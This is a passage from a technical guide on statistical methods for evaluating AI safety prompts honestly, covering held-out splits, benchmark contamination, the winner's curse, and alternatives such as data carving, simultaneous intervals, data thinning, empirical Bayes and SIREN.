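The developer can avoid the problem by fixing the random seed beforehand or by reporting every split. Nakajima reported all five, with gains of 8, 6, 5, 10 and 1 points. The average gain is 6 points, so reporting only the best split would have overstated it by 4. In the weakest run, one change had produced a measured gain of 9 points partway through, but Nakajima reported the final gain of 1 because picking the best moment would also have meant selecting on the outcome.

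Drawing a new split after development has begun can be risky, even for a good reason. Lee found that the ambiguous test tasks came from only two templates and never exercised the agent's main method for spotting ambiguity. Lee kept the frozen split and reported this weakness instead of drawing a more suitable split.

### Published safety prompts in training data

A split can stop being held out even if the developer does nothing. Companies train language models on large amounts of public text, which may include published safety prompts and discussions of the right way to answer them. A later model may then have learned how to respond to those prompts. Some benchmarks include a *canary string*, a unique text that helps companies find the benchmark and remove it from their training data. This works only if companies search for the string and every copy of the prompts still includes it.

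How this affects a comparison depends on the arms. Suppose a model has learned to refuse half of the 200 held-out prompts and would respond unsafely to 15% of new ones.

- If the arms are system prompts for this model, exposure can hide a real effect. A system prompt that halves the risk would lower the unsafe rate by 7.5 points on new prompts but by only 3.75 points on this set.
- If the arms are two models and only the newer one has seen the prompts, exposure can create an effect. Two models that are equally safe on new prompts would appear to differ by 7.5 points.

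Exposure could also make a model look worse, for example if it has learned an unsafe response that someone published alongside the prompt. A random split of the benchmark won't reveal these effects, because publishing the benchmark exposed both halves. The developer needs prompts that were written after the model's training data was collected and have been kept private since. Rewording the published prompts and comparing results on the two versions is easier, but exposure to the originals may also affect how a model responds to close paraphrases.

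### Checking a predictor but not the claimed effect

Sometimes the held-out data is clean but tests the wrong claim. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found this problem in research on using data to make decisions, such as which customers should receive a discount. They collected 55 papers published in *Management Science* over ten years that reported how much a new decision rule would improve results. All but two calculated the improvement from a model's predictions of what would have happened under the new rule.

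Many of the papers gave no justification for this. Others pointed out that the model was accurate on held-out data, but that accuracy was measured on decisions people made in the past. The new rule favours options that the model rates highly, so the winner's curse can make the predictions for those options too optimistic even if the model is accurate on average.

Bastani and colleagues measured the possible error by simulating a program that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They designed the data so that no method could do better than random assignment. The usual evaluation still showed employment gains of about 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% in published studies of real programs. The published gains may still be real, and one of the research teams later responded with estimates that don't rely on a predictive model.

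Training the choosing model and the evaluating model on separate data doesn't solve the problem, because both can make the same systematic errors. If past assignments were random, researchers can instead use only the held-out cases where the old assignment matched the new rule. This measures real outcomes, but it can leave very few cases.

A safety developer could make the same mistake with a program that writes ten replies to each request and sends the one a predictor rates safest. Suppose every reply has a true 15% risk of being unsafe, and the predictor's risk estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The chosen replies will have an average predicted risk of about 7.3%, although their true risk is still 15%. Testing the predictor on replies that weren't selected this way wouldn't reveal the gap, because its errors on those replies average zero.

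Unlike the refugee researchers, who can see each person settle in only one city, the developer can give the same request to both the old and the new system. The developer should therefore measure the claimed improvement by judging the responses that both systems actually give to held-out requests.

### What a study should record

Readers can't detect most of these problems from a final result. A useful record covers four things.

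| Record | What to include |
|---|---|
| Looks taken | Every run on the held-out split, including failed and partial runs, what the developer learned from it, and what changed afterwards |
| Candidates tried | The number of arms, judge criteria, item filters and random splits tried, and how many candidates reached the held-out split |
| Date of freezing | When the items, arm, measure and test became final, and when the first held-out result arrived |
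| Exposures | Any person, program or model that had access to held-out items during development, and any near-duplicates in the development split |

Any information that could influence a later choice counts as a look, even a colleague's remark that the new prompt "did worse on the test". Latif and colleagues' disclosure of earlier runs on their 200 test prompts belongs in the first row, and Lee's five phrases belong in the last. A cryptographic fingerprint of the files is better evidence of when they were frozen than a statement written afterwards.

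If a report doesn't mention such choices, that is only weak evidence that there weren't any. Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression*, argue that statistical methods should assume unreported, informal selection, because analysts rarely stop at one method if its results disappoint them. A reader with a complete record of the choices can at least estimate how much they biased the results. A modest correction is enough for ten prompts written in advance, but a prompt rewritten ten times, each time after someone checked the held-out score, needs to be tested on new data.

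If the record shows that held-out results or items influenced the choice, the developer should relabel the split as development data and collect new items for the final measurement. The old results remain useful for choosing among arms.

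## Can valid estimates be had without setting data aside?

A held-out split leaves the developer fewer items both for choosing a prompt and for estimating its effect. In the example with eight safety prompts, holding out half of the 400 items widens the interval from ±3.1 points to ±4.4. The result also depends on how the items are randomly divided. Two developers who divide the same 400 items differently may choose different prompts. Even if they choose the same one, the difference between their held-out effects has a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

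Several methods, including RULER's bootstrap correction, use every item for both choosing and estimating. The other methods make different assumptions, and some work poorly with yes-or-no labels.

### Why a split wastes information

In *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2017) judge a test by its *selective error rate*, which is how often it gives a false positive among the cases where someone ran it. Suppose researchers measure many prompts that have no effect, and test only those whose measured effect is more than one standard error from zero. Each prompt has a 5% chance of a measured effect beyond 1.96 standard errors, but because the researchers skip most of the prompts, 16% of those they test will be false positives. Raising the cutoff to 2.41 standard errors brings the rate back to 5% without holding out any data.

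A held-out split also keeps the selective error rate at 5%. But according to Fithian and colleagues, splitting is *inadmissible* under general conditions, meaning that another procedure has the same error rate, detects real effects at least as often in every case, and detects them more often in some.

A simple case shows why. Let x₁ and x₂ be a prompt's improvement on the development and held-out splits, measured in standard errors, and let δ be its true improvement in the same units. The developer takes the prompt forward only if x₁ is above 1. Among prompts that go forward, the two results have the joint density

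> f(x₁, x₂) = φ(x₁ − δ) × φ(x₂ − δ) / P(x₁ > 1)

where φ is the normal density. Dividing this by the density for a useless prompt (δ = 0) gives

> likelihood ratio = constant × e^(δ(x₁ + x₂))

The ratio depends on the results only through their sum, x₁ + x₂. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test with a given error rate accepts the improvement where this ratio is largest, which here means where the sum is large. The usual held-out test does not use x₁, so it is less powerful for every δ above zero.

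In the running example, the developer would take a prompt forward if it looked at least 2.2 points safer in development, then accept it if it was at least 4.2 points safer over all 400 items. Of the useless prompts that go forward, 2.5% would pass, the same as with a held-out interval. But a prompt that truly lowers the unsafe rate by 4 points would pass about 57% of the time instead of 44%. The higher cutoff is needed because the ordinary cutoff for 400 items, 3.1 points, would let through 13% of the useless prompts that go forward.

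Fithian and colleagues call this method *data carving*. It requires the developer to know the exact rule for taking a prompt forward and the form of the noise. The calculation becomes harder with several competing prompts, and *Inference conditional on selection*, a review of such methods by Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), notes that software for it is not readily available. The inadmissibility result applies to selective error, not to the family-wise error rate (the chance of at least one false positive among several tests), which Holm's correction controls.

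### Intervals that cover every arm at once

The developer can also make the intervals wide enough that all eight are likely to be right together. Whichever prompt they then pick, its interval is one of the eight. The simplest way is to divide the permitted 5% error equally among the arms:

> interval for each of K arms: measured effect ± z × SE, where z leaves 0.05 / 2K in each tail

With eight prompts, z is 2.73 and the interval from all 400 items is ±4.3 points. This is about as wide as the interval from a split, but the developer has chosen among the prompts using twice as many items. The interval widens to ±4.8 points with 20 prompts and ±5.5 with 100.

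These *simultaneous intervals* suit yes-or-no labels, because the evaluator can replace the normal formula with exact bounds when few labels change. They also remain valid however the developer picks an arm, even on a hunch, as long as the list includes every arm the developer might have picked. But they don't correct the estimate itself. If all eight prompts have no effect, the winner's measured effect over 400 items still averages −1.6 points.

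The guarantee is also an average over all the arms that might have won. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a set of candidates, one of which was better than the rest by four standard errors, and computed simultaneous 90% intervals. The winner's interval contained its true value in 98.3% of the simulations. This happened 100% of the time when the best candidate won, but 81.1% of the time when another candidate won by luck. A developer who picks the wrong prompt is therefore more likely to have an interval that misses its true value. For this reason, Neufeld and colleagues prefer methods whose intervals are right 90% of the time whichever candidate wins, though they acknowledge that other statisticians disagree.

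### Intervals conditional on the winner

Conditional inference gives that stronger guarantee. The version for winners assumes that each arm's estimate has independent normal noise with a known standard error. It takes three steps:

1. Find the winner and the runner-up.
2. Treat the winner's result as a draw from a normal distribution with everything worse than the runner-up's result cut off, since the arm could not have won with a worse result.
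3. Keep every true effect under which the observed result would not fall in the most extreme 2.5% at either end of that distribution.

Neufeld and colleagues credit this interval to Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's *Inference on Winners* (2024), which considers testing several public programmes in a trial and then adopting the one that did best.

The width of the interval depends heavily on how close the runner-up's measured effect was to the winner's. Suppose the winning prompt has a measured effect of −6.0 points with a standard error of 1.6 and, for simplicity, that the arms are independent.

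| Runner-up's effect | Ordinary 95% interval | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −9.1 to −2.9 | −9.1 to −2.6 |
| −5.5 | −9.1 to −2.9 | −8.6 to +13.0 |

The correction hardly changes the interval when one prompt is the clear winner, but it makes the interval useless when the contest is close. A result just beyond the cut-off point could come from a strong prompt with a typical result or a poor prompt with a very lucky one. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the average width of such intervals is infinite. Safety prompts that differ only in wording will often have close results, so this problem would be common.

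Adding a little random noise to the results before choosing avoids the infinite widths. In Neufeld and colleagues' simulations of a different task, dividing data into groups with similar outcomes, this gave narrower intervals than sample splitting for the same quality of choice. But each selection rule needs a new calculation. Conditional inference is also only approximate with yes-or-no labels. Each arm needs enough items with differing labels for its estimated effect to be roughly normally distributed, and the calculation must account for the items and baseline that the arms share.

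### Splitting information within each result

A developer can also divide the information in each result instead of dividing the items. Suppose a prompt's measured effect over all 400 items is E, with normal noise and a known standard error. The developer draws a random number W with an average of zero and a standard deviation equal to that standard error:

> choose the prompt using E + W
>
> estimate its effect using E − W

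The covariance of the two quantities is Var(E) − Var(W), which is zero. For normal variables this makes them independent, so the choice doesn't affect the error in the estimate. Statisticians call this *data thinning*. The variance of E − W is twice that of E, so the interval is again ±4.4 points, as if the developer had estimated the effect on half the items. If the noise variance is instead k times Var(E), the estimate is E − W/k, and a larger k makes the estimate more precise but the choice less reliable.

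Unlike an ordinary split, this method uses every item for both the choice and the estimate, so neither half can get the harder items by chance. But the result still depends on the random draw of W. When arms share items, their noise values must also have the same correlations as their measured effects.

Neufeld and colleagues point out that a single yes-or-no label cannot be thinned. A count can be, but thinning "30 unsafe responses out of 200" amounts to an ordinary random split of the 200 responses into two sets.

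*Data fission* is a broader method in which the two parts may depend on each other. For example, the developer could flip each label with a probability of 20%, choose a prompt using the flipped labels, and then estimate its unsafe rate from the original labels, accounting for the flipped labels already used. If the true unsafe rate is 15%, an item marked unsafe after flipping has a 41% chance of being unsafe in the original data, and an item marked safe has a 4% chance. Researchers have used fission on yes-or-no data, but Neufeld and colleagues warn that the estimation step can be surprisingly difficult and that standard software can't do it.

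Thinning the average effects is therefore the more practical option for safety labels, provided there are enough labels for the averages to be roughly normal. The developer must choose using only the noisy averages. If they read the unsafe responses to decide which prompt to keep, they see information the noise was supposed to hide.

### Pulling estimates toward the average

The earlier formula for arms with varying true effects gives the share of the winner's lead that is noise. *Empirical Bayes* methods remove that share from every arm's distance from the average:

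> corrected effect = average effect + s² / (s² + e²) × (measured effect − average effect)

As before, s is the standard deviation of the true effects and e is the standard deviation of the noise specific to each arm. Suppose the eight prompts have an average effect of −2 points over 400 items and the winner has a measured effect of −6. If s is 1.6 and e is 1.12, the formula keeps 67% of the winner's 4-point lead over the average, so the corrected effect is −4.7.

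This correction needs no separate adjustment for the developer's choice of arm. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with that spread, the corrected figure is the average true effect of all arms that would get the same measured result, whichever one the developer picks. The method also uses all the data and tends to give a smaller typical error than the raw effects.

The formula's weakness is its assumption about the true effects. With only eight arms, the developer's estimate of s is poor, so in the example the share of the lead that the formula keeps could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The formula also treats the arms as a single group. If one arm is unlike the rest, as map-reduce was among Gringras's scaffolds, the formula still pulls its effect toward theirs. This would make an exceptionally dangerous arm look too safe.

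Empirical Bayes works with yes-or-no labels when there are hundreds of items per arm. When unsafe responses are rare, it needs a version based on counts.

### Averaging over many splits with SIREN

Averaging over many random divisions of the data makes the result depend much less on any one of them. Zhang and colleagues do this in SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split Evaluation), a method for reporting results after an automated search for good prompts. SIREN still needs some data set aside, because it scores the prompts on a pool of items that the search never used, but it divides that pool at random many times instead of using a single fixed division.

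1. The search ends, and the researcher freezes a shortlist of K prompts.
2. The researcher divides the pool at random into a scoring part and an evaluation part.
3. Each prompt gets a score Sₖ on the scoring part, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into weights.
4. The researcher measures each prompt again on the evaluation part, which gives Tₖ, and takes the weighted average of these results.
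5. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4 with new divisions, usually ten in all, and averages the results.

The weights and the result of one division are

> wₖ = exp(Sₖ / τ) / (exp(S₁ / τ) + … + exp(S_K / τ))
>
> result = w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + … + w_K T_K

A small τ gives nearly all the weight to the best-scoring prompt, and a large one spreads the weight evenly. The weights change smoothly with the scores, which the proof behind SIREN's confidence interval requires. If the researcher always took the best-scoring prompt instead, one changed label could change which prompt is selected and make the result jump.

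The interval comes from a bootstrap over items. An item affects the estimate directly when it is in the evaluation part, and indirectly, through the weights, when it is in the scoring part. SIREN adds up both influences over all the divisions to get one contribution ψᵢ for each of the M items. It then simulates the error in the estimate many times:

> simulated error = (1 / M) × Σ ζᵢ × (ψᵢ − average ψ)

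Each ζᵢ is a fresh random draw from a standard normal distribution. The spread of 2,000 simulated errors gives the interval. This method is fast because it doesn't repeat the search or the divisions. In one test it took 7.5 milliseconds, compared with 281 milliseconds for a bootstrap that repeated all the divisions. In similar tests, the two methods' intervals had almost the same width.

### SIREN's simulations

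In simulations with 100 to 2,000 items and up to ten prompts, SIREN's 95% intervals contained the true value of its target 93.9% to 95.9% of the time. Going from one division to five narrowed the interval by 22%, but going from five to ten narrowed it by only another 4%, because the extra divisions reuse the same items.

Another simulation compared smooth weights with picking the better of two prompts in each division. Smooth weights gave coverage between 93.7% and 96.0%, while picking the better prompt gave coverage as low as 89.8% when the prompts differed moderately. With a moderate difference, the winner changes from division to division and the change matters, but the bootstrap for a hard choice doesn't account for this variation. The problem doesn't arise when the prompts are equally good, because it doesn't matter which one wins, or when one is far better, because it wins every time.

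Zhang and colleagues simulated two systems with unequal numbers of arms, one with 50 prompts and one with 3. All the prompts were equally good, and each system was scored on 500 items. Reporting each system's best score overstated the first by 4.0 points and the second by 1.5, so the system with more prompts came out ahead in 94.0% of trials. SIREN's average error for the 50-prompt system was 0.3 points. In a related test with 50 equally good prompts, an ordinary 95% interval around the best score contained the true value only 49.3% of the time, and every miss was too favourable. The same type of interval centred on SIREN's estimate contained the true value 95.1% of the time, so the ordinary interval was wide enough and its main fault was where it was centred.

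### SIREN on real prompts

Zhang and colleagues also tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. Two search programs generated prompts for eleven open models at four computing budgets, using 100 questions per subject. This gave 176 combinations of program, model, budget and subject. Each shortlist had six or ten prompts, and the evaluation pools had 1,251 mathematics questions and 1,101 law questions.

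The main comparison measures every method against SIREN's own target, the performance of the weighted rule. The best score on the full pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above that target, depending on the subject and search program, while SIREN's average error stayed between −0.20 and +0.08. But the best prompt can outperform the weighted rule, so the 1.0 to 3.1 point gap isn't all bias. An appendix measures each method against its own target instead.

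| Method | Average error against SIREN's target | Average error against its own target | Correct on whether the tuned prompts beat the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the whole pool | 1.85 | 0.22 | 165 of 176 |
| Single split | 1.67 | 1.28 | 126 of 176 |
| Ten splits, best prompt in each | 1.30 | 0.56 | 148 of 176 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 0.24 | 165 of 176 |

(Errors are in percentage points, ignoring their sign. The last column uses each method's own target.)

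Using ten splits instead of one cut the error by more than half, which shows how much a single result can depend on how the data is split. Two features of the comparison favour the best score on the whole pool. First, the comparison treats the benchmark's recorded scores as the true targets, so a prompt that happened to suit these particular questions counts as truly good. The 0.22 therefore leaves out most of the winner's curse. Second, the last column puts the single split at a disadvantage, because it compares a tuned score from half the pool with the default prompt's score on all of it.

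SIREN can also handle responses that vary between runs. In one test, a model answered the same questions ten times with each of five prompts, and its answers switched between right and wrong for 11.6% of the question–prompt pairs. SIREN's 95% intervals still had 95.05% coverage. Safe/unsafe labels are binary, like right/wrong ones, so the method should suit safety tests, although Zhang and colleagues tried it only on tests of ability.

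### A selection rule and a chosen prompt

SIREN estimates the performance of a rule that scores the shortlist and then picks a prompt at random according to the weights. It doesn't estimate how well a specific prompt performs, which is what a developer about to deploy that prompt wants to know.

In the MMLU-Pro experiments, the two quantities could be far apart. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1, which makes the weights nearly equal because the scores lie between 0 and 1. If one of ten prompts scores 40% and the other nine score 30%, the best one gets a weight of 10.9%. SIREN therefore estimated something close to the plain average of the shortlist. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, with random search and the smallest budget, the best prompt on the shortlist scored 32.4% and the default prompt scored 32.5%, but SIREN's estimate was 21.3%. That estimate is accurate for someone who picks from the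 shortlist almost at random, but a developer would deploy the prompt that scored 32.4%.

A smaller τ brings the rule closer to picking the best prompt but brings back the jumps that make the interval unreliable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule and the usual practice of deploying the best prompt can have different targets. When they repeated the whole search ten times in one setting, the weighted rule averaged 34.4% and the prompts the searches returned averaged 35.2%. The data were too few to show that SIREN's target was within one point of what a full search and deployment would achieve.

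SIREN's target is useful to someone comparing what different search programs would typically produce. Simultaneous intervals are more relevant to a developer with a handful of finished safety prompts.

### What a single split can do that the others can't

The table compares the methods for a developer with 400 items.

| Method | Items used to choose / to estimate | What the developer must know about the choice | Main cost | Yes-or-no labels |
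|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single split | 200 / 200 | Only that it used no held-out results | Fewer items for each task | Suitable |
| Data carving | 200 / 400 | The exact rule | Difficult calculations | Approximate |
| Simultaneous intervals | 400 / 400 | Every arm that could have been chosen | Estimate stays too favourable | Suitable |
| Conditional interval | 400 / 400 | The exact rule | Very wide in close contests | Approximate |
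| Data thinning | 400 / 400, with added noise | That it used only the noisy effects | Same loss of precision as a split | Average effects only |
| Empirical Bayes | 400 / 400 | Every arm, and that the arms are alike | Depends on the assumed spread | Approximate |
| SIREN | 400, divided repeatedly | A frozen shortlist and a smooth rule | Doesn't estimate one chosen arm | Suitable |

(SIREN's 400 items exclude those used to write the prompts.)

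The third column is the best argument for a single split. The earlier proof that a held-out estimate is unbiased also covers informal choices, such as rewording a prompt after reading some unsafe responses. Nobody can write such a choice down as a rule and calculate the distribution of the results given that choice, or list every prompt the developer might have written if the responses had been different. Neufeld and colleagues likewise point out that a split can handle unrecorded exploration, while full conditional inference can't. Fithian and colleagues want to replace splitting with a more powerful method, but they agree that even a non-expert can follow the justification for splitting.

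The inadmissibility result is consistent with this. It shows that a better test exists for each fully specified rule, but a developer can construct that test only if they can specify the rule.

A developer can also combine the methods. They can use informal judgement on the development split to narrow eight prompts to three, freeze those three, and run them all on the 200 held-out items. Because the list of arms is fixed before the held-out run, simultaneous intervals are valid for whichever of the three they pick, even if they use the held-out results to choose. Each interval is ±5.4 points, one point wider than if they had tested only one prompt on the held-out items.
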